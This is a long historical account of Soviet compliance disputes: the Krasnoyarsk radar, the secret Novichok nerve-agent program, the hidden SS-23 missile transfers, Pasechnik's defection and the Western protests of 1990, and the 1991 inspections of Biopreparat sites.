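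Gorbachev next offered to turn the Krasnoyarsk site into an international center for space research. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in September 1988 Shevardnadze asked Shultz why anyone would destroy a radar that scientists could use. Shultz answered that the Soviets could easily convert it back. He had no objection to a space center as long as the radar was gone. Shevardnadze also complained that new American radars at Fylingdales and at Thule, in Greenland, broke the ABM Treaty because they stood outside American territory. Shultz replied that the treaty allowed the United States to modernize radars already at those sites in 1972. The Soviet side said the replacements were a different and far more powerful type. That complaint was arguable, but it did not make the Krasnoyarsk radar legal.

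Nitze and Timbie specified that the Soviets would have to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them. If the buildings remained, the Soviet Union could rebuild the radar faster than the treaty's drafters had intended. The United States was thus demanding that the Soviets end the violation and give up the means of repeating it. The BWC offered no similar basis for demanding the removal of standby plants.

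In September 1989 Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush in a letter to take down the radar without conditions. On October 23 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation of the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, and that Soviet foreign policy was now to acknowledge mistakes instead of concealing them. Dismantling had just begun by late May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

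Hoffman doubts that the leaders needed so long to learn the truth, since Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum on the radar two years earlier. The officials who signed it put "violations" in quotation marks and never conceded one, so the memorandum proves only that Shevardnadze knew the American case in detail. But they were already discussing what they could get for dismantling the equipment, and Katayev had by then called the radar a breach, so the delay after 1987 was due more to bargaining than to ignorance.

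The admission also helped Moscow by removing an obstacle to a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Reagan's supporters had cited the radar as a reason to go ahead with American missile defenses, and The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that this argument had vanished, "as Shevardnadze no doubt intended."

### The chemical weapons that Moscow declared

No treaty in force in the 1980s prohibited countries from developing, making or storing chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol banned only their use, and diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating a fuller ban. The United States also had large stocks and resumed production in December 1987 after an 18-year break.

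Gorbachev gave public assurances while the talks continued. In April 1987 he announced in Prague that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons and was building a plant to destroy them. In October the Soviet army invited the Geneva negotiators to Shikhany, its chemical weapons site near the Volga, and showed them its standard munitions. In December the Soviet government declared that its stocks did not exceed 50,000 tons. In September 1989 Shevardnadze and Secretary of State James Baker signed a memorandum in Wyoming under which the two countries would exchange data on their stocks and allow visits. Gorbachev and Bush signed an agreement in June 1990 to end production and destroy most of their stocks, but it never came into force.

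Meanwhile, Soviet chemists continued a secret program, code-named Foliant, that had been developing new nerve agents since the early 1970s. The agents later became known as Novichok, Russian for "newcomer". Vladimir Uglev, one of the designers, described 15 years of work on hundreds of compounds. He worked in the Shikhany area, where the army had taken the diplomats in 1987. Like the American scientists who toured the military medical institute in Leningrad in October 1989, the diplomats saw what their hosts had chosen to show them, and they could not learn from the tour what work was going on nearby.

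In *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, Waller collected the accounts of Uglev and other insiders late in 1993. Waller was campaigning for the scientists and relied heavily on their word, but several of them described the same program independently. One of them, Andrei Zheleznyakov, a chemist at the program's Moscow institute, said his superiors had cut safety precautions to finish testing a new agent in time to compete for the 1987 Lenin Prize, a top state award. A leak poisoned him. The KGB made his doctors promise secrecy and told them he had eaten a bad sausage, much as Soviet officials had blamed meat for the deaths in Sverdlovsk. The institute suspended the project for a year and then resumed it. Zheleznyakov went public in late 1992 and died in July 1993.

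Anyone who heard Gorbachev's Prague statement would have assumed that the Soviet Union was giving up on new chemical weapons. The statement was about production and did not mention research, so on a narrow reading Foliant arguably did not contradict it, although chemists cannot test an agent without making some of it. In his report that December, Reagan asserted that Soviet chemical capabilities were still growing "contrary to their public claims", but the public version contained no evidence and did not mention a new class of agent.

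In 1991 Gorbachev personally awarded the Lenin Prize to leaders of the chemical weapons program, including General Anatoly Kuntsevich. The award suggests that he knew about the new Novichok agents, but the generals may have hidden them from him. A former employee of the institute told a Russian magazine that the generals had cautiously based their prize application on an older agent that Moscow had already declared in Geneva.

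The Wyoming memorandum did not lead Russia to disclose Foliant. Waller writes that it required each side to provide detailed lists of the compounds it was developing, with amounts and locations, but that Kuntsevich's office had supplied none by December 1993. By then Kuntsevich was in charge of destroying Russia's chemical weapons and was asking Western governments for up to a billion dollars to do it. Mirzayanov said the generals wanted the money partly to pay for more work on new agents. Waller offers no financial records to support this, so it is only an allegation from someone who knew the men involved.

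### Vil Mirzayanov and the late listing

Vil Mirzayanov had worked for many years at the Moscow institute, where part of his job was to keep foreign intelligence services from detecting its work. In September 1992 he and the chemist Lev Fedorov described the program in the newspaper *Moscow News*, and Mirzayanov also spoke to *Izvestia* and the *Baltimore Sun*. He gave no formulas, but the Security Ministry, the successor to the KGB's domestic branch, arrested him for revealing state secrets. It held him for 11 days, until reformist legislators got him moved to house arrest. In March 1993 Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a secret decree that retroactively made the disclosures a crime.

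Security officers searched newspaper offices, questioned the *Baltimore Sun*'s correspondent for three hours, and opened a criminal investigation of Uglev, who lost his job after publishing his own account. Joshua Lederberg, who had led the American side in the academy talks on biological weapons, urged Russia to drop the case against Mirzayanov. Otherwise, he reasoned, the world would have to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth. This is a good argument, because an invented weapons program is not a state secret. But the prosecution alone could not show how far the work had gone, since officials might have been protecting a smaller secret in the article. A closed trial began in January 1994, and prosecutors dropped the charges that March for lack of a crime.

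Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. The convention, which came into force in 1997, bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so it prohibited the new Novichok agents from the start. But its routine declarations and inspections rely on lists of named chemicals, and the Novichok agents were not listed. Russia declared about 40,000 tons of older agents and reported in 2017 that it had destroyed them all.

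In March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. In November 2019, 27 years after Mirzayanov's article, the convention's members agreed to add agents of this kind to the lists, partly on a Russian proposal. The change was the first ever made to the lists and took effect in June 2020. Waller had called for the listing in 1993, when it might have forced Russia either to declare the program or to file a false declaration.

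### Seventy-two missiles in allied hands

The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-23s, short-range missiles that could carry nuclear or conventional warheads, by November 1, 1989. It destroyed all 239 that it had declared. Early in 1990, after the Berlin Wall fell, East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its own SS-23s. The United States learned only then that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had any. The three countries had 72, nearly a quarter of all the SS-23s now known. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty came into force.

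The INF Treaty was not entirely clear about missile transfers. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister 2005) reproduces the official American analysis. Articles I and V required each party to eliminate all of "its" missiles in the banned categories, and Article VI prohibited producing or flight-testing any more. American lawyers read these articles together as also banning transfers after the signing on December 8, 1987, since each party had to destroy all the banned missiles it owned at that time. But the only parties were the United States and the Soviet Union, and the treaty did not require their allies to destroy missiles the allies already owned.

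The date of transfer therefore mattered. A missile that Moscow had really handed over before the signing was no longer "its" missile, and the ally could lawfully keep it. A transfer in the almost six months between the signing and the treaty's entry into force on June 1, 1988, would have broken the treaty on the American reading but still fitted the Soviet explanation.

Washington's strongest legal argument was about warheads. Under a "program of cooperation", an ally holds the missiles while a superpower controls their nuclear warheads. The treaty's protocol on elimination required both sides to destroy re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads through the atmosphere, once they were released from such a program. In September 1991 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that the Soviet Union had in effect run an undisclosed program of this kind with its three allies. The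 agency reaffirmed an earlier finding that Moscow had "negotiated in bad faith", and added that Moscow had "probably violated" the protocol by failing to destroy the re-entry vehicles properly.

Soviet negotiators were accused of bad faith because they had discussed eliminating a whole class of missiles without mentioning that their allies had dozens of them. The charge did not depend on the exact dates of the transfers. Hafemeister, who worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee when it reviewed the issue, points out that the Americans had not asked. One reason was that Washington did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles West Germany had under a similar arrangement with the United States. The American government had helped create the gap in the treaty, although the West German missiles were public knowledge and West Germany later destroyed them.

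Other American complaints about Soviet compliance with the treaty concerned two SS-12 missiles still at a base they should have left, launchers parked just outside a site's boundary, and a ten-day dispute over X-raying missiles at a factory gate. Moscow resolved most of these after talks. But inspectors could visit only declared sites, and nobody had declared the 72 SS-23s. Germany and Czechoslovakia said they would destroy theirs, while Bulgaria made conflicting statements and did not finish destroying its missiles until 2002. The Bush administration kept pressing for the destruction of all the SS-23s but told the Senate that the issue should not delay the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

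### Which violations outsiders could see

| Activity | How it came out | What it broke | Moscow's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | A satellite saw it in 1983, about two years into construction | The ABM Treaty, then in force | Denied it for six years, then admitted it and began dismantling the radar |
| Foliant nerve agents | Scientists described the program in 1992, about 20 years after it began | At first only public assurances and, by Waller's account, the 1989 memorandum; from 1997, any work on weapons would have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention | Prosecuted Mirzayanov and investigated Uglev |
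| SS-23 transfers | East Germany announced in 1990 that it had the missiles | Probably the INF Treaty's elimination protocol; the transfers themselves were legal if Moscow made them before the signing | Said the transfers came before the treaty took effect |

The radar was the easiest to detect because it was enormous and could not move, and its shape and direction revealed its purpose. The nerve agent program was harder to detect because it needed only laboratories and test sites, in a country that openly had chemical weapons. The West learned of it when some of the chemists spoke out. The missiles were large enough to photograph, but they were mobile and belonged to armies that the treaty did not cover. American intelligence missed them for at least a year and a half after the treaty took effect.

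Visibility only partly explains why the two cases differed. The United States could make demands about the radar only because it knew the radar existed, but it also had leverage. It made the radar a condition of further arms agreements, which gave Gorbachev a strong reason to concede. Before 1993 no treaty gave Washington similar leverage over chemical research. The institutions also differed, since the Security Ministry treated Mirzayanov's disclosures as a crime while Russia's elected leaders were seeking Western help with disarmament.

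Some of the charges that American officials made from a distance were wrong. In 1987 Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of the limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, says six agencies had split three to three on the charge. The accusers had misjudged how the different rock at the two countries' test sites affected the seismic signals. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 helped correct the mistake, and Bush withdrew the charge in 1990.

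The radar confession was therefore poor evidence that Moscow was telling the whole truth about its weapons. Shevardnadze and Zaikov, who had both signed the 1987 memorandum, had also discussed how to hide the biological weapons program. When Shevardnadze admitted the radar violation to parliament in October 1989, he said the Soviet Union no longer concealed its mistakes, but American satellites had already been photographing the radar for six years.

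## Vladimir Pasechnik's defection and the secret protests to Moscow, 1989 to 1990

In late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik slipped away from his KGB escort on a business trip and defected to Britain. He was 52 and had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad since the mid-1970s. British officials questioned him for months. In May 1990, Britain and the United States protested secretly to Moscow, using what he had told them. The Soviet government replied in August that it had no biological weapons.

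### How a physicist came to run a weapons institute

Pasechnik studied physics at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute and then researched the biological uses of polymers, according to an obituary in The Irish Times, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. In 1974 the Defense Ministry offered him his own laboratory, the Institute of Especially Pure Biopreparations, with an unlimited budget and permission to recruit 400 of the best scientists. Its official purpose was to help Soviet microbiology catch up with the West. But *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), an article based on Pasechnik's first interview, reports that he had to fight the bureaucracy for staff, equipment and property, and that the institute began work in earnest only in 1980.

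Nobody told him directly what the institute was for. He said he found out from top-secret papers his superiors sent him. The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001) adds that he grew suspicious when military officers who specialized in biological warfare arrived to work there. At first he carried on because he believed the Soviet Union had to keep up with the Americans, as the KGB told everyone in the program. When he could no longer believe this, he tried to turn the institute toward medicine. His superiors refused to let him test a compound he hoped would treat cancer, and used it in the weapons work instead. He told Urban that he defected out of "disgust" and a wish to help stop the program.

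He also said he learned only after defecting that the BWC banned his work. The claim is convenient for a defector and a little hard to accept from a man who had read secret papers on the program's aims, but it is possible. Christopher Davis, one of the British officials who debriefed him, thought that some of the Biopreparat staff he met in 1991 had probably never heard of the BWC (Frontline, *Dr. Christopher Davis*). Pasechnik could in any case describe the institutes accurately without knowing the law.

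Pasechnik also headed an organization called Pharmpribor, which sent him to France and gave him a chance to leave. The Times reports that he lost his minder there and went to the British Embassy in Paris, and that the British quickly took him to London. Urban writes that he defected while on business in Britain, and the Irish Times obituary says he was at a scientific conference. The Paris version is the most detailed of the three. His wife and children were able to join him only later.

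### What he told the British

Davis, who later wrote *Nuclear Blindness*, had served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff since 1987. Analysts there had been debating whether any Soviet program was tactical (for use on a battlefield) or strategic (able to change the outcome of a war by striking the enemy's homeland). Shortly after Pasechnik arrived, Davis's superior handed him a message about what the defector was saying. Davis recalled that his heart sank as he read it, because he learned from it that a large part of the program was strategic.

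Over the next few months Pasechnik described a network that covered the whole Soviet Union and had operated continuously since the early 1970s, and he could explain how its parts fitted together. His own institute did not handle the most dangerous microbes because it was in the middle of a city. Institutes at Obolensk, outside Moscow, and Koltsovo, in Siberia, did that work, and the program had a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. Urban puts Biopreparat's workforce at 25,000 and its annual budget at 100 million rubles in the 1980s. According to the Irish Times obituary, the network made some agents only in test quantities but was ready to produce more for weapons that the military planned to use as a last resort. Pasechnik also knew that Biopreparat's council had discussed uses outside a declared war, which a government could deny.

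Pasechnik does not seem to have exaggerated. His figure of 25,000 employees is lower than any later estimate. He told Urban he doubted that the weapons he worked on would have been effective in battle, and that one of the program's main projects was still unfinished when he left. Others made larger claims on his behalf. The Irish Times obituary, for example, says the program had a large capacity to produce a new weapon by 1987.

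Davis's conclusion that the program was strategic may also have gone too far, because Pasechnik had established what the program's managers wanted to build but not what the armed forces already had. He had reported research on using cruise missiles, but the finished weapons that Leitenberg later identified could not have reached most of the United States. Their limited range was less reassuring for Britain, which Soviet bombers could easily reach.

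### Why one witness counted for so much

British analysts already believed that the Soviet Union was cheating. Davis says that by the mid-to-late 1980s they were "firmly of the opinion" that it had a substantial secret program. They knew much of its outline, he says, but lacked detail, especially about weapons. They also faced skepticism, as academic critics had attacked the intelligence agencies over Sverdlovsk and Southeast Asia. Davis says a government has to be very sure of its facts before it openly criticizes anyone on such a major political issue.

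Official language was correspondingly cautious. In December 1987 a British defense minister, Ian Stewart, told Parliament that the Soviet Union's microbiological research was "capable of exploitation" as a source of biological warfare agents (Hansard, 1987), which could be said of any country with a large drug industry. The Americans were blunter in public and were also pursuing the matter through diplomatic channels. In a May 1989 cable, *Demarche to Soviets on BWC* (1989), the US embassy in Moscow asked Washington for the missing part of a démarche, a formal protest or request, that it was due to deliver about the treaty. Pasechnik defected five months later, so he cannot have been the reason for the démarche.

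Western analysts had learned about as much as they could from remote monitoring. A satellite photograph could show the Leningrad institute's buildings but not their purpose, which Pasechnik knew from official papers he had read. He also came from the supposedly civilian biotechnology industry, the half of the program that Western analysts understood least, and he could explain that the military had been his customer all along.

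A defector may be lying, mistaken or a plant, and the Irish Times obituary says that officials at first treated Pasechnik's information with caution because the West knew so little about him. Davis's account suggests that colleagues from several fields, who took part in the debriefing, could check his answers against the fragmentary reports they already had. He had never seen those reports, so a story that connected them was unlikely to be invented. Stronger confirmation came later, from Western visitors to the sites in 1991 and from Alibek in 1992.

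There was also much that Pasechnik could not have known, such as how the military meant to use the weapons and what went on in the Defense Ministry's own institutes. After October 1989, the West therefore knew a good deal about the civilian institutes, which earlier analysts had largely missed, but still knew little about the military ones.

### The decision to say nothing in public

Davis says the British told the Americans about Pasechnik very early. On December 2 and 3, 1989, about five weeks after the defection, President Bush met Gorbachev on ships off Malta. Hoffman reports, without giving a reason, that Bush did not bring up the Soviet biological weapons program.

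The most likely explanation is that it was too soon. The debriefing would continue for months, and Moscow could easily have denied an accusation based on a defector who had been only partly questioned. Bush also had much else to discuss, since the Berlin Wall had fallen less than four weeks earlier. Davis's remark that the Americans knew early does not prove that anyone had briefed the president in detail. A better answer might be in the "Biological Weapons" folder that the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library lists among the 1989–1990 files of Condoleezza Rice, then the White House specialist on the Soviet Union.

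This explanation no longer works by the spring, when British officials had written their papers and sent them, in Davis's words, "right the way up to the very top." Ministers still disclosed nothing. In March 1990 the Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that several developing countries were probably working on biological weapons despite the BWC. He did not mention the Soviet Union, but the question had been about developing countries and did not require him to. In April the member of Parliament Tam Dalyell asked the Defence Ministry what evidence it had that civilian biotechnology could be diverted to offensive programs. The minister, Archie Hamilton, replied that the potential existed but that further details "would not be in the public interest" (Hansard 1990). Pasechnik's name did not appear in the British press until January 1993.

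There was a serious case for keeping quiet because Gorbachev looked weak to the people who would have had to accuse him, as documents published by the National Security Archive (2020) show. A few weeks before the 1990 Washington summit, the American ambassador in Moscow, Jack Matlock, described a "crisis of political power" and a leader more embattled than in control. Secretary of State James Baker wrote to Bush from Moscow in May that Gorbachev was "clearly squeezed" and would react strongly to any step that caused him problems. Baker found Shevardnadze distracted and a little overwhelmed. For the first time, Shevardnadze read out his entire arms control brief in front of his delegation, which Baker took as a sign that the military was gaining influence.

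Washington wanted these two men to agree to a united Germany inside NATO, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, another on conventional forces, and restraint toward Lithuania, which had declared independence in March. A public scandal over biological weapons could have put all of this at risk, and might have helped the generals and party officials who already thought Gorbachev had conceded too much. A private protest would give him a chance to close the program without being humiliated. Pasechnik's family was also within the KGB's reach, at least for a time.

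The case against keeping the protests secret begins with the radar at Krasnoyarsk, over which the United States had openly accused Moscow and held up arms agreements. Gorbachev had given way, and he did not lose power as a result. American officials also did not think him too fragile to be threatened over other issues. In May 1990 Baker warned that Soviet pressure on the Baltic republics would hold up a trade agreement that Gorbachev badly wanted. They could have made a similar threat over biological weapons.

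By staying silent, the American and British governments also kept the facts from people with a right to them. More than 100 countries belonged to the BWC and were exchanging information on the assumption that the forms were accurate. Legislators would soon vote on new arms treaties with the Soviet Union, which both governments knew was breaking an old one. The slow, private approach also gave Moscow time to prepare. Protecting the source was a good reason to withhold Pasechnik's name, but a weaker reason to withhold the accusation, because the Soviet authorities already knew that he had left and what he could reveal.

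These objections concern two decisions, and the decision to protest in private is much easier to defend. A government that wants a rival to abandon a secret program has some reason to let it do so quietly, at least at first. But the published record of 1990 contains no sign that London or Washington told Gorbachev what would happen if he refused. According to The Times, Alibek later said that Pasechnik's revelations had prompted Gorbachev to end the program. If so, the defection had some effect even without a threat, but not in 1990, when the Soviet government denied throughout the year that it had a program to end.

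### Moscow argues over how much to admit

Soviet officials quickly understood that Pasechnik could expose them. Records of their discussions survive in the papers of Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee staff member who had privately conceded in 1986 that the radar broke the ABM Treaty. The Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* places him in the Central Committee's Defense Industry Department and later on Gorbachev's presidential staff. He therefore saw much of the correspondence among the party, the Foreign Ministry and the Defense Ministry, though not what the generals wrote to one another.

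The earliest document Hoffman published from this period is a draft reference note dated December 19, 1989, on the causes of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Its author observed that people at home and abroad kept asking about the outbreak. Senior officials had discussed how to answer and decided to keep to the story that it was natural, but the author hinted that the military compound might have been involved. Less than two months earlier, Shevardnadze had told parliament that Soviet foreign policy now meant acknowledging mistakes.

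His ministry then made a small attempt to act on that. On January 5, 1990, it sent 15 people a draft resolution for the Central Committee. Under the draft, Moscow would tell the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and offer to exchange some information with the United States about the accident and other biological weapons questions. The draft fell far short of a confession, but an investigation would at least have reopened a matter the government had treated as closed since 1980.

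Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected on January 10. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound and that there should be no exchange with the Americans, because an exchange would contradict all the Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons.

Yazov's second reason undermines his first. If the Soviet Union had never had such weapons, exchanging information about its biology would have supported those statements rather than contradicted them. He may have felt no need to be careful, since he assumed the people he was writing to knew the secret, but some of the 15 may not have known it.

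The Foreign Ministry gave in the next day. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, explained that the draft had contained "unfortunate ambiguous wording," which he removed. In another memo, Katayev and a colleague on the Central Committee staff complained that Karpov should never have circulated the secret draft, which had gone to 15 Soviet officials, and that he had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons.

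This was partly a case of reformers losing to hard-liners. The Foreign Ministry wanted more openness than the Defense Ministry, and it lost within a day. But Katayev, who had been candid about the radar inside the government, sided with secrecy this time. Denying the radar had been gaining Moscow nothing, because American satellites had photographed it. In January 1990, by contrast, no Western government had yet confronted Moscow with what Pasechnik had said, and officials could still hope that the old story would be believed.

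### The protest of May 14 and Zaikov's letter

On May 14, 1990, the American and British ambassadors, Jack Matlock and Sir Rodric Braithwaite, delivered a joint démarche in Moscow. Their countries and the Soviet Union were the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). One of the officials they saw was Alexander Bessmertnykh, first deputy to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, who took detailed notes. The ambassadors told him that they had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons program.

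The May date for this protest is much better supported than the March or April dates in some accounts, because it comes from Soviet papers written at the time, including the notes of a man who was in the room. Shevardnadze's reply to Baker that August also refers to questions Baker had raised "in May and July." Davis's recollection probably explains the confusion. He says the president and the prime minister had authorized the démarche by April, then goes straight on to describe the ambassadors' visit. Authorization in April and delivery in mid-May would fit all of this.

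Gorbachev quickly requested a report on the program, and on May 15 Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the military industries for the Politburo, sent him and Shevardnadze a typewritten letter. Hoffman calls it a very selective account of the program's history and activities, and takes it as evidence that Soviet officials lied to one another and to their own president as well as to foreigners.

The letter shows that Gorbachev had at least some details in writing by that date, but not how much he had known before. When the military industries were accused, he asked Zaikov, the man responsible for them. Zaikov had every reason to make the program look smaller, older or more innocent than it was, and no independent Soviet inspector or journalist could correct him. Only the two ambassadors were likely to give Gorbachev a fuller account.

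On the same day Zaikov, Shevardnadze, Yazov, the head of the KGB and two others signed a memorandum on how to handle Baker, who was about to arrive in Moscow. The CPSU Politburo (1990) approved it on May 16 with a set of directives. These cover missiles, bombers, tanks, Germany and Lithuania at length, and biological weapons in a single paragraph near the end. Soviet negotiators were to speak well of the consultations that had begun with the Americans and say that Moscow meant to remove the existing concerns "as far as possible" before the BWC's members met to review the treaty in September 1991. They were also to propose that the two governments draft an agreement on confidence-building and openness by the autumn.

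None of these instructions addressed the accusation itself. They offered Baker a process with a deadline 16 months away. The same directives required negotiators to confirm that the Krasnoyarsk radar would be "dismantled to the ground" in 1990 and 1991, so officials knew how to write an instruction that ended a violation.

### Zagorsk, Camp David and the Kremlin

On May 17 Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing in Zagorsk, a monastery town about 40 miles northeast of Moscow. They rode in Shevardnadze's limousine with two interpreters and no aides. In the car, Baker gave Shevardnadze a short paper on what the United States knew about the program. Baker recalled that Shevardnadze said "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out."

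Shevardnadze can hardly have needed to check. Zaikov had addressed the May 15 letter to both him and Gorbachev, Shevardnadze's own deputy had received the ambassadors, and his ministry had lost the argument with Yazov in January. Baker recalled him speaking in the present tense, so he may have been choosing his words carefully. He may also have believed part of what Zaikov had written. Either way, he was not candid with Baker, even though Baker had asked him in a car, where nobody from the Defense Ministry was listening.

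The next day Baker spent five hours with Gorbachev, and they discussed the Soviet side's wish for a way to check on nuclear cruise missiles aboard American warships. Gorbachev quoted Reagan's favorite proverb, "trust but verify," and suggested a symbolic arrangement of two ships a year. Baker refused. Gorbachev asked whether the American position was that no foreigner should ever set foot on an American ship, and Baker admitted that Washington would prefer that. The United States was turning down inspectors in the same week that it challenged Moscow over hidden laboratories. The Navy's reluctance did not excuse a secret weapons program, but it gave Soviet officials who disliked the idea of visits an easy reply.

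Gorbachev arrived in Washington at the end of May wanting credits and a trade agreement. "We need some oxygen," he had told Baker. Bush refused the credits. After a personal appeal from Gorbachev, he signed the trade agreement despite criticism over Lithuania, so that Gorbachev would have one success to take home. On June 2 they went to Camp David, where they discussed biological weapons in private. According to the National Security Archive, which follows Hoffman's book here, Gorbachev took up the subject with Bush directly. Bush had already given him the trade agreement, the obvious thing to bargain with.

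Margaret Thatcher met Gorbachev in the Kremlin six days later. The Foreign Office had written a two-page brief on biological weapons for the trip, dated June 1, and her private secretary, Charles Powell, had put the subject on his list for the meeting. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union* entry for the Downing Street record of the talk lists Lithuania, biological weapons and the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky among the topics.

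The tone was still warm. Powell (1990), in *Prime Minister's Meeting with President Gorbachev in the Kremlin*, describes Gorbachev as "very equable and good-humoured throughout." Thatcher promised him her full support, "both privately and publicly." Most of the conversation was about Germany. Less than a month after receiving Zaikov's letter, Gorbachev said that a united Germany should confirm that it renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. If he believed what Zaikov had told him, he may have seen no irony in saying this.

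The program thus came up in Gorbachev's talks with Western leaders at least twice in one week. Urban gives two versions of how Gorbachev responded to the allegations. In one, he flatly denied that the Soviet Union did offensive research. In the other, he simply kept promising, until the coup attempt of August 1991, to look into it. He may have done both on different occasions. The British record is still incomplete because the government has retained Downing Street's file on biological and chemical weapons policy for January 1989 to May 1991, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation.

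### "We have no biological weapons"

In July 1990 Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper, this time in Paris. The two were due to meet again in early August near Lake Baikal in Siberia, and the Soviet side now had to give a real answer. Officials met in Zaikov's office on July 27 and July 30 to draft what Shevardnadze would say. Zaikov, who had written the misleading letter to Gorbachev in May, was in charge of the reply.

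The talking points, *Biological weapons*, are dated August 1. Shevardnadze was to tell Baker that "at the present time" no Soviet activity breached the BWC, and that the country had no biological weapons. He was to add that the political leadership had examined the question, taken "special decisions" and instructed the authorities to ensure strict compliance. The government was considering a law that would make violations a crime, as American law already did. It still hoped to sign the agreement on openness before September 1991, and it proposed joint research on defense against biological weapons.

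The central statement was false. The Soviet Union still had research institutes and standby plants whose purpose was to make weapons, and Biopreparat's offensive work had not ended. But the drafters had worded parts of the text carefully. The phrase "at the present time" did not rule out past violations. An attentive reader could also have found a hint of an admission in the reference to special decisions to make officials comply, since a government that had always complied would not have needed them. Some of the drafters may have meant it as one, or as preparation for saying later that the problem had existed and was over.

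Shevardnadze came close to admitting this in his memoirs. He wrote that Baker might have had some doubts about his honesty because of "an unpleasant story" that he did not intend to tell, and added that "lying is always unproductive." He did not say whether he had known in August 1990 how much of his brief was untrue, but after January and May he must at least have known that his own government did not tell the truth about the subject.

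In the part of its reply that had practical consequences, Moscow offered to let Americans visit, and even work at, the biological facilities that Washington had named. Without Pasechnik, the Americans could not have named the right ones. But the offer covered only the named sites. Soviet officials could tell from the American list which sites the West had not found, and they would have advance notice of every visit to the listed ones. The two sides argued over the terms for the rest of 1990, and in January 1991 a small British and American team set out for four sites, one of them in Leningrad.

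## Inspections, confession and deadlock, 1991 to 1996

Soviet officials had months to prepare before the British and American team reached Moscow in January 1991. The long talks on terms had covered the length of each visit, the size of the team, tape recorders, vaccinations and the boundaries of each site. David Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, writes that the delay gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare a cover story for each institute. Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the visits on both sides. The fullest Soviet account is the memoir by Alibek and Handelman. Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief, had directed its concealment efforts since 1988 and hosted the visitors.

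Each side inspected the other in several rounds:

| Date | Visitors | Places |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Biopreparat institutes at Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Fort Detrick, Dugway, Pine Bluff and a vaccine laboratory at Swiftwater |
| November 1992 | American and British, as observers | Pasechnik's old institute in St. Petersburg, the former Leningrad |
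| October 1993 | American and British | Pokrov and Berdsk |
| January 1994 | American and British | Omutninsk and, for the second time, Obolensk |
| February and March 1994 | Russian | Two Pfizer sites and Plum Island in the United States, Evans Medical in Liverpool |

### Four institutes in January 1991

According to Alibek, the Foreign Ministry let the Defense Ministry and Biopreparat decide which sites to open. General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the Defense Ministry refused to let foreigners into any military site. Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, offered his own organization's sites instead and told Alibek to work out which ones it could "sacrifice." About a dozen of Biopreparat's sites did only weapons work. Alibek wanted to keep the visitors away from Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk because nobody could explain away the industrial equipment there. Kelly says the four sites were on the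 list because Pasechnik had known them well. Both accounts can be true, since Alibek picked the Leningrad institute knowing that the visitors were bound to ask for it.

The team had 15 members, including interpreters. Christopher Davis, who had helped debrief Pasechnik, led the British group. The Americans included Frank Malinoski, a clinical investigator at the Army's biological defense laboratory, according to PBS. Kelly says the members knew their own fields but had little experience of verification. They had two days at each site, and Alibek planned to waste as much of that time as possible. The bus driver had orders not to hurry, and the institute directors had stocked vodka and cognac.

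At Lyubuchany, south of Moscow, the director talked about his research for most of the morning and then served a large lunch, leaving only a few hours that day for the inspection. Alibek says this was an easy stop because the institute did mostly theoretical and defensive work. Kelly describes all four institutes as devoted to weapons research, which may be too sweeping for Lyubuchany.

Obolensk was much harder to explain. Its director, General Nikolai Urakov, told the visitors that they could see whatever they liked but might have to spend two weeks in quarantine if they entered certain laboratories. Quarantine was unnecessary because Alibek had just had the whole site disinfected, but the threat kept the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers. Then Davis took out a map, apparently based on satellite photographs, and pointed to the building that held the newest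 and largest explosive test chamber.

His guide there, a senior scientist named Petukhov, first could not find a key and then said the light bulb had burned out. When Davis switched on a flashlight, Petukhov tried to grab it. Alibek had to concede the rules allowed flashlights. Davis went back, found dents and pits in the walls near the door, and said they came from explosives. Petukhov said workmen had made them with hammers while fitting a badly made door.

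The scientist's story about hammers was a mistake. Alibek had told the staff to admit the explosions and say that they were testing defenses, which the BWC permits. A damaged wall in a defensive laboratory proves very little, but inventing a story to explain it showed that the scientist thought the truth was worse. At dinner Davis told Alibek that the visitors did not believe a word they were hearing.

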